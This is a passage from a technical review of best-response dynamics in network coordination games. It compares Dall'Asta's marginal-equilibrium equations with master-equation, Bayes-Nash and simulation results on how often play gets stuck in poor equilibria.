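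The K = 4 case also shows that the marginal equations are limited because they do not contain the starting level ρ0. In the equations, every positive trial value of a, however small, leads to 1, but Dall'Asta's simulated play stops at low coordination when few players start on 1. The equations therefore model play only from an even start.

### The approximate master equation

The other method tracks how many players are in each situation. Gleeson (2011) developed it in *High-accuracy approximation of binary-state dynamics on networks* for processes in which each member of a network is in one of two states, such as infected or healthy, and changes state at a rate that depends on its neighbours. Best response fits this description because a player's next move depends only on her threshold, her action and the number of her neighbours playing 1.

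Suppose that all players have K neighbours and need τ of them on 1. Let q₀(m) be the share of the population that plays 0 and has m neighbours on 1, and let q₁(m) be the same for players on 1. If each player has one turn per unit of time on average, then for m below τ

dq₀(m)/dt = q₁(m) − [(K − m)β + mγ] q₀(m) + (K − m + 1)β q₀(m − 1) + (m + 1)γ q₀(m + 1)

The first term represents players on 1 who switch to 0 because they have too few neighbours on 1. The other terms come from neighbours switching actions. Each of a player's K − m neighbours on 0 switches to 1 at rate β, which raises her m by one, and each of her m neighbours on 1 switches to 0 at rate γ, which lowers it by one. If m is at least τ, the first term becomes −q₀(m), because players on 0 with that many neighbours on 1 switch to 1. A matching set of equations covers the players on 1.

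The rates β and γ come from the same shares. A neighbour on 0 of a player on 0 joins if she has at least τ neighbours on 1 herself. To find how common such neighbours are, we count links between two players on 0:

β = Σ (K − m) q₀(m), over m ≥ τ, divided by Σ (K − m) q₀(m), over all m

For K = 3 and two neighbours needed, an even start gives the same chances as before: an agreeing neighbour wants to switch with probability β = 1/4, and a disagreeing neighbour with probability γ = 3/4. These probabilities change with the shares during play, which stops when nobody wants to switch.

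The equation is approximate because it uses one β and one γ for all players on 0. In reality, a player's neighbours may be more or less likely to switch depending on what has happened around them. The equation still keeps more detail than the two standard approximations, which Gleeson shows follow from simplifying it further. Mean-field theory treats a player's neighbours as random draws from the population, and pair approximation tracks only how often linked players are in the same state. In a later paper, *Binary-state dynamics on complex networks* (2012), Gleeson finds excellent agreement with simulations for threshold models of spreading, where the full system reduces to two equations.

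When thresholds or degrees vary, each combination of threshold and degree needs its own set of shares. Dall'Asta handles this by drawing a large sample of representative players, each with a degree and a threshold, and following the probabilities for all of them together.

### Comparing the predictions with simulated play

Dall'Asta tests both methods on random regular graphs with K = 4 and on Erdős-Rényi networks with an average degree of 5. Play begins from an even start, and he varies the mean threshold for standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. For each setting he records the average, lowest and highest final ρ over 10,000 runs with 10,000 players each. The master equation uses 100,000 representative players.

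He describes the agreement between the master equation and simulated play as "pretty good". The marginal equilibrium does about as well with far less calculation. He also values it because it builds on his hypothesis about thin support, whereas the master equation reproduces the outcome without explaining it.

He also compares play with Bayes-Nash equilibria, which economists often use for network games when players know only part of the network. In these equilibria, each player knows her own degree and threshold but only the distribution of everyone else's. She chooses the action with the higher expected payoff, given the chance that a neighbour plays 1, and in equilibrium that chance must match how players actually behave. Dall'Asta finds that two such equilibria coexist for some thresholds, and that they have little to do with where best response stops, especially when degrees and thresholds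 vary.

Solving his equations for K = 4 gives a sense of the difference:

| Mean threshold | Marginal ρ, spread 0.1 | Bayes-Nash ρ, spread 0.1 | Marginal ρ, spread 0.2 | Bayes-Nash ρ, spread 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.00 or 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.03 or 1.00 |
| 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.00 or 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.02 or 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 or 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.01 or 0.99 |

The table lists only stable solutions. For mean thresholds above 0.5 the two actions swap roles, so a mean of 0.52 with a spread of 0.1 gives a marginal ρ of 0.28. The marginal equations have a single stable solution in each of these cases, and it moves gradually as the mean threshold changes. Under the Bayes-Nash equations, almost the whole population ends up on one action, but the equations do not determine which.

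### Why Bayes-Nash equilibria miss

The two approaches give different results when K = 3 and θ = 0.35. If each neighbour independently plays 1 with probability ρ, the chance that at least two of three do so is 3ρ² − 2ρ³. Setting this equal to ρ gives the equation Dall'Asta solves for the Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Like the marginal equations, it has a solution at 1/2, but its solution there is unstable. Starting from 0.6, one step gives 0.65, and further steps lead to full coordination. The marginal equations instead go from 0.6 to 0.57 and return to 1/2.

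In the Bayes-Nash calculation, a small majority for action 1 makes everyone slightly more inclined to choose 1, so the majority grows. On a network, players respond only to their own neighbours, so two neighbours who depend on each other can keep each other at 0 even when a majority elsewhere chooses 1. The term Q in the marginal equations represents these pairs. It adds equally to both actions, which pulls the prediction away from the extremes. The Bayes-Nash calculation has no such term because a player who knows only the distribution of types cannot condition her action on what one neighbour does.

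The Bayes-Nash concept fails here because it is meant for players who must choose without seeing their neighbours' actions. Under best response, a player sees those actions and reacts to them. The difference matters most where people have few neighbours. A player with two neighbours, for example, always sees none, half or all of them playing 1, however the rest of the population is divided.

Dall'Asta's equations for the Bayes-Nash case also have an inconsistency. He states that a player chooses 1 when the expected share of neighbours on 1 is at least her threshold. Under that rule, the chance ρ that a neighbour plays 1 should equal the share of players with thresholds at or below ρ, so ρ = F(ρ). He instead prints the usual mean-field equation, which averages over the actual number of neighbours on 1, but such a player does not know that number. Correcting the equation does not fix the Bayes-Nash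 prediction, because with a spread of 0.1 and a mean of 0.48, the stable solutions of ρ = F(ρ) are also almost exactly 0 and 1.

### What a match in coordination levels can prove

Dall'Asta compares only ρ with simulated play. He does not report how many supporters the players have where simulated play stops. From the marginal equations, he calculates the share of links that join two mutually dependent players and finds it above zero wherever best response stops with both actions in use. But because this share is calculated from the model, it shows that the hypothesis is self-consistent, not that the simulated players depend on one another to the same extent.

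A theory can also predict ρ correctly and be wrong about support. With K = 3 and θ = 0.35, the two actions have identical rules, so an even start leads to ρ = 1/2 on average no matter how much support players end up with. The marginal equations, the master equation and an equal-weight average over all equilibria all give 1/2, but the equal-weight average also implies that 60 per cent of players are marginal.

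The marginal equations have no adjustable parameters, yet they reproduce ρ over a range of thresholds on two kinds of network, where a theory without mutual dependence fails. This supports the view that dependence between neighbours stops one action from spreading everywhere, but it does not establish that players have only the minimum number of supporters. The master equation's success is even weaker evidence for such thin support, because the method does not assume it.

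### Direct measurements of support

Physicists had measured average support in the same process two decades before Dall'Asta's paper. In *Steady State Behavior of Mechanically Perturbed Spin Glasses and Ferromagnets*, Dean and Lefèvre (2001) studied magnetic spins on random regular graphs. The spins start at random and follow the same rule as the spins on the ring, which is best response under majority rule, with indifferent players keeping their current action. For K = 3, ties cannot occur, and the rule is identical to the one at θ = 0.35.

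They simulated 100 systems of 10,000 spins for each degree and report the average energy at which the spins first get stuck. With energy defined as on the ring, the energy per spin equals K/2 minus the average number of supporters. For K = 3 the energy is −1.045, so players have 2.545 supporters on average. Since every player at the end has either two or three supporters, 54.5 per cent must have three, and the remaining 45.5 per cent are marginal.

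| Neighbours (K) | Supporters needed | Typical equilibrium | Best response, simulated | Best response, master equation | Full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.40 | 2.55 | 2.53 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.72 | 3.01 | 3.01 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.65 | 3.90 | 3.87 | 5 |

The last four columns give the average number of supporters per player. The values for a typical equilibrium come from the cavity method with equal weight on all equilibria. The master-equation values come from Dean and Lefèvre, who derived an equation for the number of agreeing and disagreeing neighbours. Their equation has the same form as the approximate master equation when the rule treats both actions alike. It reproduces the exact solution for the ring and slightly underestimates support on these networks.

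For all three degrees, players have more support where best response stops than in a typical equilibrium. The comparison is cleanest for K = 3, because ρ is about 1/2 in both cases and the share of marginal players follows from the average. That share is 45.5 per cent after best response and 60 per cent in a typical equilibrium. If "superficial" means that best response selects equilibria with unusually little support, the measurement contradicts that description, as the exact solution did on the ring.

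The marginal-equilibrium equations err further in the same direction. With a = 1/2 and K = 3, a player's neighbours split two to one with probability 3/4 and all agree with probability 1/4. Taken literally, this makes 75 per cent of players marginal. This figure is rough, because the beliefs behind a may be wrong, but it shows that the model omits the support a player gains when neighbours who disagree with her later switch. The model omits this support because each player revises only once, in response to her neighbours' choices at that time.

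The word still fits in a weaker sense, because nearly half the players for K = 3 would switch if one neighbour did, while nobody would at full agreement. But most players have at least one more supporter than they need, so it is inaccurate to say that players have the minimum number on average.

Dean and Lefèvre also ran the process with links of both signs, half rewarding neighbours for matching and half for differing. The spins got stuck at the same energy as before, to within about one part in a million, even though no arrangement satisfies every link in the mixed system. The amount of support that players build up from an even start therefore seems to depend on events close to each player, and hardly at all on whether any outcome would suit everyone.

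Later studies have measured support in other ways that are harder to apply to Dall'Asta's claim. In *Order-disorder transition in the zero-temperature Ising model on random graphs*, Pournaki, Olbrich and colleagues (2022) calculated the share of each player's neighbours on the other action at the end of 10,000 runs on Erdős-Rényi networks, and recorded the full distribution. Most players had no disagreeing neighbours, while a considerable proportion had exactly half their neighbours on each action and were indifferent.

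The first of these findings is less informative than it looks. Pournaki and colleagues chose the average degree so that about half the runs ended in full agreement. Nobody in those runs has a disagreeing neighbour, so pooling all runs guarantees a large group with complete support. The indifferent players must come from the other runs, and they show that thin support is common there. However, indifferent players in these simulations always switch when they get a turn, so they may change action indefinitely without affecting the energy, whereas under Dall'Asta's tie rule they would choose 1.

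*Absorbing states of zero-temperature Glauber dynamics in random networks* (2011) tracks the share of links that join players on different actions, starting from exactly equal numbers on each. The average number of supporters is the average degree multiplied by one minus this share. When degrees vary, this average doesn't show how many players are marginal, because a well-connected player may have many more supporters than she needs while her neighbours have just enough.

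Another approach is to disturb an equilibrium and see how much changes. *Behavioral alignment in social networks* (2025) simulates best-response play until it settles, adds one random link, and counts the switches before play settles again. Coordination games needed fewer switches than games in which players prefer to differ from their neighbours. If nearly everyone were marginal, a new link could set off many switches, so the result fits the evidence that many players have more support than they need. But the study compares two types of game, and a fair test of Dall'Asta's claim would compare equilibria that best response reaches with other equilibria of the same game.

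*Backtracking Dynamical Cavity Method* (2023) uses a newer method of calculation that starts from the states where play ends and works back through the last few steps. Earlier versions of the cavity method followed the first few steps from the start. The newer method estimates the final energy, and hence the average support, on random regular graphs. It applies to players who all revise at once, so its values may differ from those for best response in random order.

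All of these measurements of support treat the two actions alike. Dall'Asta's main cases have varied thresholds with a mean below 1/2, which favours action 1, so the players who stay on 0 may have less support to spare than those on 1. One could easily measure this by counting each player's supporters beyond the number she needs in a simulated end state, separately for the two actions.

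## Simulations of best response from random starts

The most direct way to find out where best response stops is to simulate it. Physicists did this long before Dall'Asta's paper, under the name zero-temperature Ising dynamics. In their models the two actions, 0 and 1, are equally good, so play reaches an optimum if everyone ends on the same one.

### Grids with equally good actions

Spirin, Krapivsky and Redner, in *Freezing in Ising Ferromagnets*, simulated square grids of up to 512 by 512 players. They joined opposite edges so that every player had four neighbours. Exactly half the players started on each action, and indifferent players switched half the time. They ran at least 100,000 simulations for each grid size.

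On large grids, about a third of the runs ended in stripes and the rest in full agreement. A stripe is a band of players on one action, at least two players wide, that runs all the way around the grid. On a square grid, a player on the edge of a stripe has three neighbours on her own action and one on the other, so she has no reason to switch. Most striped outcomes have one stripe on 1 and one on 0, of similar width. Extrapolated to an infinitely large grid, the share of runs ending in stripes is 31.5 per cent for square grids and 34.4 per cent for triangular ones, where players have six neighbours.

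Stripes form because players on the same action gather into patches. Indifferent players at the corners of a patch can switch, which lets the borders straighten and the larger patches grow. A patch wide enough to wrap around the grid has no corners left. If indifferent players always kept their actions, play would stop much sooner, because any square block of four players on the same action could then persist.

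A striped outcome is far from both optima, but most players in it match all four of their neighbours. On the largest grid, the exceptions are the 2,048 players along the two borders (0.8 per cent of the population), who each match three.

Stripes are also rare among possible outcomes. Spirin and colleagues count roughly 10²¹ striped patterns on a grid of 100 by 100 players, and about 10¹⁰²⁰ equilibria in a random network of the same size with K = 3 and θ = 0.4. A third of the runs still end in stripes, so a large share of runs can end in poor equilibria even when there are comparatively few of them.

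Dall'Asta's players choose their starting actions independently, so the initial split between the two actions is not exactly even. On a grid L players wide, the typical imbalance |2ρ0 − 1| is about 1/L. Spirin and colleagues find that an initial majority matters only if L|2ρ0 − 1|^1.5 is not small, and for independent choices this quantity is about 1/√L. On a large grid, independent choices should therefore give nearly the same result as an exactly even split. A majority whose share stays fixed as the grid grows, such as 55 per cent, always wins in the end.

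In three dimensions, where each player has six neighbours, play almost never reached an optimum. With 30 players along each side of the cube, about one run in a thousand ended in full agreement. In most of the others, each action formed a single connected body that ran through the cube in all three directions. Some indifferent players in these outcomes, which physicists call blinkers, keep switching forever without gain. The share of mixed links falls roughly in proportion to 1/L, where L is the number of players along each side, so on a large cube most players again agree with all their neighbours.

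### What a small advantage changes on a grid

Spirin and colleagues then added a magnetic field, which increases every player's gain from choosing action 1 by the same amount. On the square grid, a weak field makes players who would otherwise be indifferent choose action 1 and changes no other choice. This gives the same best responses as a threshold between 1/4 and 1/2.

Action 1 then takes over a large grid from any positive starting level, as the result by Lee and Valentinyi suggested, because growing clusters of 1s keep meeting other clusters. The striped equilibria still exist, since a player on 0 at a straight edge has only one neighbour on 1 and needs two. But a stripe of 0s lasts only if it contains no growing clusters of 1s, which is extremely unlikely in a random start.

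On the cubic grid, a weak field corresponds to thresholds between 1/3 and 1/2, so a player needs three of her six neighbours on action 1 before she plays it. If too few players start on action 1, their clusters stop growing and both actions survive. In the simulations, the critical starting share is well below 31 per cent, so a weak field is still enough for action 1 to take over when half the players start on it. A stronger field is needed only when few players start on action 1. With thresholds between 1/6 and 1/3, a player needs only two neighbours on action 1, and it takes over from any positive starting share.

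### Random networks with equally good actions

Simulations on random networks seem to contradict one another. In *Freezing in random graph ferromagnets*, Svenson placed up to 10,000 players on networks with a fixed number of randomly chosen links. The main runs used 50 networks with 10 random starts on each, and indifferent players always switched. With an average degree of 2 or 3, play got stuck with both actions in use, but with an average degree of 8, it quickly reached full agreement.

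In Svenson's simplest example of a trap, two linked players choose different actions, and each has two other neighbours who choose the same action as she does. Each player needs two matching neighbours to keep her action, so neither will switch. Neither has a supporter to spare, which is the kind of thin support Dall'Asta had in mind.

By contrast, Olle Häggström proved that full agreement fails at every positive average degree if that degree stays fixed while the population grows without limit. To see why, suppose a player has three neighbours, two of whom have no other links. If the player and those two neighbours start on 0, they stay on 0 whatever the rest of the network does. On an Erdős-Rényi network, the expected number of such groups is about Nz³e^(−3z)/2, which grows in proportion to N. Some groups will start entirely on 0 and others entirely on 1, so a large enough network can never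 agree completely.

These groups quickly become rare as z rises, from about one for every 600 players when z = 3 to one for every 8 million when z = 7. The theorem is therefore barely relevant to a network of 10,000 well-connected players, and another mechanism must cause any failures there.

In *Comparison of voter and Glauber ordering dynamics on networks*, Castellano, Loreto and colleagues started players at random on the largest connected part of Erdős-Rényi and scale-free networks, and made indifferent players switch. In the Erdős-Rényi runs that failed to settle on one action, the population split into two connected groups of roughly equal size, with many links between them. Repeated runs on the same network failed about as often as runs on different ones, so unusual networks were not the cause. Scale-free networks gave similar results.

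Castellano and colleagues found that, for a given average degree z, the probability of failure rises with the number of players, then falls, then rises again. They suspect this pattern is related to the size at which the network begins to have separate fragments, roughly e^z players, but could not explain the dip.

*Absorbing states of zero-temperature Glauber dynamics in random networks* distinguishes the two kinds of failure. In its simulations, indifferent players switched half the time. One set of runs used 100,000 Erdős-Rényi networks with 512 to 8,192 players and an average degree of 3, and started each network 100 times with the players split exactly evenly between the two actions. The final share of links joining players with different actions was either close to zero, when only dangling parts of the network differed from the rest, or much higher, when the population had split into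 two large groups.

The large split was less common in networks with a higher average degree when the population was fixed. As the population grew at a fixed degree, the large split eventually became more common, and the trend suggests that it is the only outcome in the limit. Better-connected networks have to be larger before this trend appears, so simulations of small, dense networks can understate how common the large split is in larger networks of the same degree.

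Pournaki and colleagues measured how the two effects balance. For every setting, they ran 1,000 random starts on each of 100 Erdős-Rényi networks, with populations between 1,000 and 100,000. Indifferent players always switched. Nearly every run on a large network ended close to either full agreement or an even split. The average degree needed for most runs to reach agreement grew at least as fast as log N, where N is the population size.

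Adding links makes coordination more likely when the population is fixed, and adding players makes it less likely when the average degree is fixed, which reconciles most of the findings. Svenson's result at an average degree of 8 can therefore be right for 10,000 players without holding for very large populations. Pournaki and colleagues also cite a theorem that the probability of full agreement tends to 1 in dense random networks, where degree grows in proportion to the number of players, N.

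Raducha and San Miguel (2021), in *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games*, simulated 1,000 players on networks where everyone has the same degree, K, with 500 random starts for each degree. With K = 3, play stopped with the players split about evenly. Some runs also got stuck at K = 5, 7, 9 and 11, but at even degrees from 4 upwards every run reached full agreement. Populations of 2,000 and 4,000 gave the same results, but that is a narrow range for detecting an effect that grows only as log N.

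Odd and even degrees give different results because ties are possible only at even ones. When indifferent players switch, borders can move until the two groups merge. *Absorbing states* likewise found no large splits on regular networks of even degree. Dean and Lefèvre's runs with K = 4 got stuck, but their indifferent players kept their current actions. On Erdős-Rényi networks, where degrees vary, the tie rule matters less. Pournaki and colleagues had indifferent players switch always, half the time or never, and found a similar transition each time.

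Thin support is much more common in these splits than on a grid. A straight border can divide a large grid in half while cutting a negligible share of its links. On a random regular network with three or more neighbours per player, every equal division cuts at least a fixed share of the links, however large the network. Some players must therefore have neighbours who play the other action, and in the splits that best response reaches, many do. The shape of the network thus strongly affects whether an outcome far from the optimum is also superficial.

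Players can use different actions in equilibrium even on very small networks. *Insights into the Structured Coordination Game with Neutral Options through Simulation* (McAlister and Fefferman, 2024) lists all the equilibria for populations of up to seven, allowing any number of equally good actions. More than half of the connected networks of six players have an equilibrium without full agreement.

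### The critical starting level

When one action is better, the starting level has a large effect on where play stops. Dall'Asta simulated 50,000 players on random regular graphs with K = 4 and θ = 0.35, a threshold at which ties cannot occur, and varied the share ρ0 who started on action 1. When ρ0 was low, play stopped at a low level of coordination, which rose gradually with ρ0. Above a critical ρ0, the final level jumped to full coordination. The same happened when thresholds varied with a standard deviation of 0.1.

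We can find limits for the critical level without a simulation. The most favourable order lets every player who wants to join do so before anyone drops. Let h be the chance that a given neighbour of a player still on 0 plays 1 when joining ends. That neighbour either started on 1 or has at least two of her other three neighbours on 1, so

h = ρ0 + (1 − ρ0)(3h² − 2h³)

Apart from h = 1, the solutions satisfy (1 − h)(1 + 2h) = 1/(1 − ρ0). The left-hand side has a maximum of 9/8, at h = 1/4. If ρ0 is below 1/9, there is a solution below 1/4, and joining stops there. On a large network, no order of moves can reach the best equilibrium when fewer than one player in nine starts on 1. The earlier argument, in which everyone who wants to drop does so first, showed that play always reaches it when half the players start on 1. The critical level of ρ0 for random order must therefore lie between 1/9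 and 1/2.

Dall'Asta noticed that the jump seems to occur at about the coordination level where full coordination begins to outweigh the mixed equilibria in his weighted count. He has no explanation for the match. He suggests that a series of local switches can't reach equilibria at higher levels because the players in them depend on one another too rigidly.

The main result for the claim about random starts is that ρ0 = 0.5 lies above the critical level. Play gets trapped in poor equilibria on this network, but only if fewer than half the players start with action 1.

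### More neighbours

Dall'Asta also varied the network one property at a time. In these simulations, all players have the same threshold. He ran 1,000 simulations for each setting, with 10,000 players unless noted otherwise.

On Erdős-Rényi networks with θ = 0.3, raising the average degree z from 6 to 10 increased the starting level needed for full coordination. But lowering θ to 0.18 at the same time, which kept θz at 1.8, made coordination easier and narrowed the range of poor equilibria.

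A calculation for players with exactly the average degree shows why:

| Neighbours | θ | Needed on 1 | Prefer 1 if 10% start on 1 | Prefer 1 if 50% start on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.30 | 2 | 11% | 89% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 3 | 7% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.18 | 2 | 26% | 99% |

The more neighbours a player has, the closer the share of them playing 1 usually is to the share in the whole population. So when only 10 per cent of the population plays 1, fewer players have 30 per cent of their neighbours playing 1. If a player instead needs only two neighbours playing 1, however many neighbours there are, a player with ten neighbours is more likely to have them than a player with fewer.

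In the last column, a higher degree helps players reach 1 from an even start at both thresholds. Half the population starts at 1, which is already above a threshold of 0.3. With more neighbours, the share of a player's neighbours at 1 tends to be closer to one half, so more players prefer 1. Dall'Asta's finding that more links make coordination harder at a fixed threshold therefore applies to low starts but not to an even start.

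### Unequal degrees

To study unequal degrees, Dall'Asta used two kinds of scale-free network with θ = 0.3. One grows by linking each new player to players who already have many links, and the other has degrees drawn from a power law. Both had intermediate outcomes over a wider range of starting levels than Erdős-Rényi networks of the same size and average degree, and the outcome of a single run was harder to predict.

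Dall'Asta had already shown, by counting equilibria, that players with few neighbours can keep playing action 1 in small clusters while most of the population plays 0. A run can end very differently depending on whether a few well-connected players switch early, since each of them affects many others.

Dall'Asta is not quite consistent about unequal degrees. When he discusses these simulations, he says that unequal degrees do not always promote efficient coordination. In his closing summary, he says that they favour it, because well-connected players rarely choose 1 in the poor equilibria. The simulations support the first, more cautious statement.

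*Behavioral alignment in social networks* reports that on networks of 30 players with an average degree of 4, more unequal degrees meant fewer equilibria. Dall'Asta found what looks like the opposite, with more equilibria on scale-free networks than on Erdős-Rényi ones. The number of well-connected players, or hubs, probably explains the difference.

The same study analyses a row of hubs, each with m followers who have no other links. A hub in the middle of the row has m + 2 neighbours. If the threshold θ lies between 2/(m + 2) and m/(m + 2), each hub and its followers can stay on either action, whatever the neighbouring hubs do, so n hubs give 2ⁿ equilibria. Ten hubs with four followers each have 1,024 equilibria at θ = 0.37, while a single hub with everyone else attached has only two. When degrees are very unequal, a population of 30 has room for only one or two hubs, but a large scale-free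 network has many.

### Triangles, cliques and long-range links

Clustering measures how often two neighbours of the same player are also neighbours of each other. Dall'Asta varied it on networks of 1,000 players with an average degree of about 4 and θ = 0.3. Higher clustering reduced the range of poor equilibria and made full coordination easier to reach. A player with four neighbours needs at least two of them to play 1 before 1 is its best response. In a triangle, two players on 1 are enough to make the third switch. If two linked players on 1 have no neighbour in common, as is usual on a random network, each needs a second supporter from elsewhere.

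His clustering coefficients were low, between 0 and 0.055, but *Behavioral alignment* found a similar effect over a much wider range. In coordination games, networks with more triangles had fewer equilibria, and players switched actions more times before play stopped, because one action could spread further.

In anti-coordination games, where players gain by differing from their neighbours, triangles had the opposite effect. They increased the number of equilibria and reduced the number of switches. With only two actions, three mutual neighbours cannot all differ, so both actions persist in each cluster and few players need to switch to reach a stable mixture.

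However, a highly clustered network can also keep play from reaching the best equilibrium if its clusters are nearly separate. Dall'Asta arranged 10,000 players in a ring of cliques, groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else, with θ = 0.3. The final coordination level rose with the starting level, more steeply for larger cliques. Equilibria existed at every level of coordination.

We can estimate the outcome from an even start by ignoring the few links between cliques. In a clique of ten, each player needs three of her nine neighbours on 1. If four or more players start on 1, the whole clique ends on 1, and if two or fewer do, it ends on 0. If exactly three do, everybody wants to switch, and the clique ends on 1 with probability 0.7, the chance that a player on 0 moves first. About 91 per cent of the cliques therefore end on 1. In cliques of 40, only about one of the 250 should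 end on 0, and with cliques of 100, play should almost always reach the best equilibrium.

When play stops short of the optimum here, most players in the failed cliques have nine supporters on 0 and need only seven. A group with few links to the outside can therefore settle on the worse action internally and have more than the minimum support for it.

Dall'Asta studied long-range links with Watts-Strogatz networks. These start as a ring of players linked to their nearest neighbours, and a share p of the links is then redirected to random players. With θ = 0.45, four neighbours and p = 0.01, the final level rose gradually with the starting level. With much more rewiring, it jumped suddenly to full coordination. Raising the average degree while keeping p at 0.01 had a similar effect.

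He attributes the gradual rise to the nearly one-dimensional structure of the network. This needs some qualification, because on an unaltered ring with four neighbours each, three adjacent players on 1 are enough to convert everyone at θ = 0.45. The three support one another, and the next player along has the two neighbours on 1 that she needs to switch. A few redirected links can block this spread, because a player who gains a fifth neighbour needs three on 1, and two converted neighbours on one side are no longer enough. The ring then breaks into stretches that settle separately. With many long-range links, these stretches disappear because the outcome in one place affects the rest of the network.

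### When the better action is the riskier one

Dall'Asta also ran simulations with θ = 0.55, where everyone playing 1 is still best for all players but action 0 is risk-dominant. He used Erdős-Rényi, scale-free and Watts-Strogatz networks of 10,000 players.

Play quickly ended at the worst equilibrium when few players started on 1. Other outcomes were common only when at least half the players started on 1. Raising the average degree hardly changed which starts led to the worst or best equilibrium, but fewer runs got stuck between the two. Unequal degrees made intermediate outcomes with many players on 1 more common, and long-range links made the best equilibrium easier to reach.

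On a random regular graph with K = 4, an even start leads to all 1 at θ = 0.45. The two actions swap roles at θ = 0.55, so an even start there must lead to all 0. Payoffs are then only 55 per cent of the best possible, yet each player has four neighbours playing 0 and needs only two to keep playing it. Dall'Asta is right about the distance from the optimum in this case, but wrong that support is thin.

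### Where an even start reaches the best equilibrium

Raducha and San Miguel provide the broadest evidence against the claim. They also simulated games in which one action pays more when everyone chooses it, using 100 random starts for each combination of payoffs. The networks had 1,000 players, each with 8, 32, 128 or 999 neighbours. In every case, best response led all players to choose the risk-dominant action, which produced the best equilibrium if that action was also the better one and the worst if it was not.

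Their rule needs an exception for odd degrees, where rounding can cancel a slight advantage, as it does with K = 3 and θ = 0.35. With K = 7 and θ = 0.45, both actions need four supporters, just as in the game with equally good actions, in which some runs at this degree got stuck. What matters on a regular network is which action needs fewer supporters:

| Random regular graph | Supporters needed on 1 and on 0 | Where an even start ends | Supporters beyond the minimum |
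|---|---|---|---|
| K = 3, θ = 0.35 | 2 and 2 | Both actions in use | 0 or 1 |
| K = 4, θ = 0.35 | 2 and 3 | All 1 | 2 |
| K = 4, θ = 0.55 | 3 and 2 | All 0 | 2 |
| K = 8, θ = 0.45 | 4 and 5 | All 1 | 4 |
| K = 8, θ = 0.55 | 5 and 4 | All 0 | 4 |

Dall'Asta's description fits only the first of these networks, and even there more than half the players have more supporters than they need. For K = 4 and K = 8, one action needs fewer supporters than the other, and every player ends up choosing it. His general statement that play from a random start gets stuck far from the best equilibrium is therefore false when all players have a threshold of 0.35 and four neighbours, which is one of his main examples. The statement is better supported when thresholds vary widely around a mean just below 1/2, because his equations then predict that play stops well short of the best equilibrium.

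*Behavioral alignment* reports similar results for small populations. Players start on each action with equal probability and keep their current action when indifferent. With θ = 0.37, the study ran 30 million simulations on each of ten networks for every network type. In coordination games, the most common outcome was always the equilibrium where everybody plays the favoured action. This is evidence about risk dominance, not efficiency, because full agreement on either action gives the same payoff in these games. In anti-coordination games, no single equilibrium accounted for a large share of the runs unless the network had hubs.

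The study also compared thresholds of 0.26, 0.37 and 0.49. On its networks with varying clustering, every player has four neighbours, so at all three thresholds a player needs at least two neighbours playing the favoured action to choose it. The three thresholds therefore give effectively the same game, and the agreement between their results is not evidence that the finding holds for different thresholds.

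*Dynamics to equilibrium in Network Games* (Cimini, Castellano and Sánchez, 2014) uses a different payoff, under which a player needs a fixed number of neighbours on 1 instead of a fixed share. Half the players start on 1, a tenth revise in each round, and indifferent players keep their current action. The results are averages over 20 runs. Whenever play reaches an equilibrium, the program switches one random player's action and continues, so the outcomes include equilibria reached after small disturbances.

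On Erdős-Rényi networks, the final level of action 1 jumped from zero to a high value as the action became more rewarding. A rough calculation puts the jump where the number of neighbors a player needs on action 1 is half the average degree, which is equivalent to θ = 1/2. Just beyond the jump, play stopped in many intermediate equilibria. This agrees with the results on regular networks, where play is most likely to get stuck when neither action has a clear advantage.

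On scale-free networks the change was gradual, because players with different numbers of neighbours adopt action 1 at different rewards. If a player needs five neighbours choosing action 1 to gain from it, a player with three neighbours can never meet the requirement, while a player with a hundred can meet it easily. Well-connected players are the most likely to choose 1 in the equilibria that Cimini and colleagues found, whereas in Dall'Asta's poor equilibria they mostly choose 0. Players with too few neighbours can never gain from action 1, so some of them may choose 0 even in the best equilibrium on these networks.

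## What noise, memory and imitation change

Best response is greedy, because a player never accepts a loss, and local, because she considers only what her neighbours are doing now. If these limits cause play to stop short of the best equilibrium, relaxing them should bring play closer to it. Players could make occasional mistakes, remember past play, copy successful neighbours or switch in groups. Each change helps under some conditions, but several can also lead players to the worse equilibrium.

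### Adding mistakes

The usual way to add mistakes is the logit rule. When her turn comes, a player with m of her k neighbours on 1 chooses action 1 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(m − θk)))

The number β measures how closely she follows her payoffs. At β = 0 she tosses a coin, and as β grows her choices approach best response. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, as an example with θ = 0.35 and β = 10 shows:

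| Neighbours on 1 | Chance of choosing 1, K = 3 | Chance of choosing 1, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 38% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 99.99% | 99.8% |

In both networks, a player following best response chooses action 1 only if at least two of her neighbours play it. With K = 3, a player with only one such neighbour gets 1 from action 1 and 1.05 from the safe action, so choosing action 1 by mistake lowers her payoff by only 0.05. The size of this loss affects her choice under the logit rule but not under best response.

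This matters for the network with K = 3, where best response from an even start stops with half the players on each action. Dean and Lefèvre's simulations imply that about 45 per cent of players are marginal there. A marginal player on 0 has one neighbour on 1, so at β = 10 about 17 per cent of all players on 0 would switch at their next turn. Only about one in 30,000 players on 1 would. A little noise therefore undoes this equilibrium through the marginal players, which backs the part of Dall'Asta's diagnosis about thin support.

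In the long run, the logit rule makes profiles with a higher potential V more likely. If two profiles differ only in one player's action, her odds of choosing 1 over 0 are exp(β(m − θk)), where m − θk is the change in V when she switches from 0 to 1. So if each profile has a probability proportional to exp(βV), switches in the two directions balance, and further play leaves the probabilities unchanged. Play eventually approaches this distribution from any starting profile.

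As β grows, nearly all the probability moves to the profile with the highest potential, which is the stochastically stable equilibrium. If all players have the same threshold θ, this equilibrium is all 1 when θ is below 1/2 and all 0, the worst equilibrium, when θ is above 1/2. In the two triangles with θ = 0.4 and β = 5, all 1 accounts for 99.4 per cent of the long-run time spent in the four equilibria, whereas best response reached it in only 28 per cent of runs.

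### Annealing and three regimes

Dall'Asta simulated the logit rule on random regular graphs with K = 4, starting from random profiles and gradually raising β from 0 to above 10, a procedure physicists call annealing. He compared the final potential with the highest possible value, which he calculated with a version of the cavity method. When thresholds vary little, the profile with the highest potential changes abruptly from the maximal equilibrium to the minimal one at a mean threshold of 0.5. When the standard deviation of the thresholds is 0.5, there is no abrupt change.

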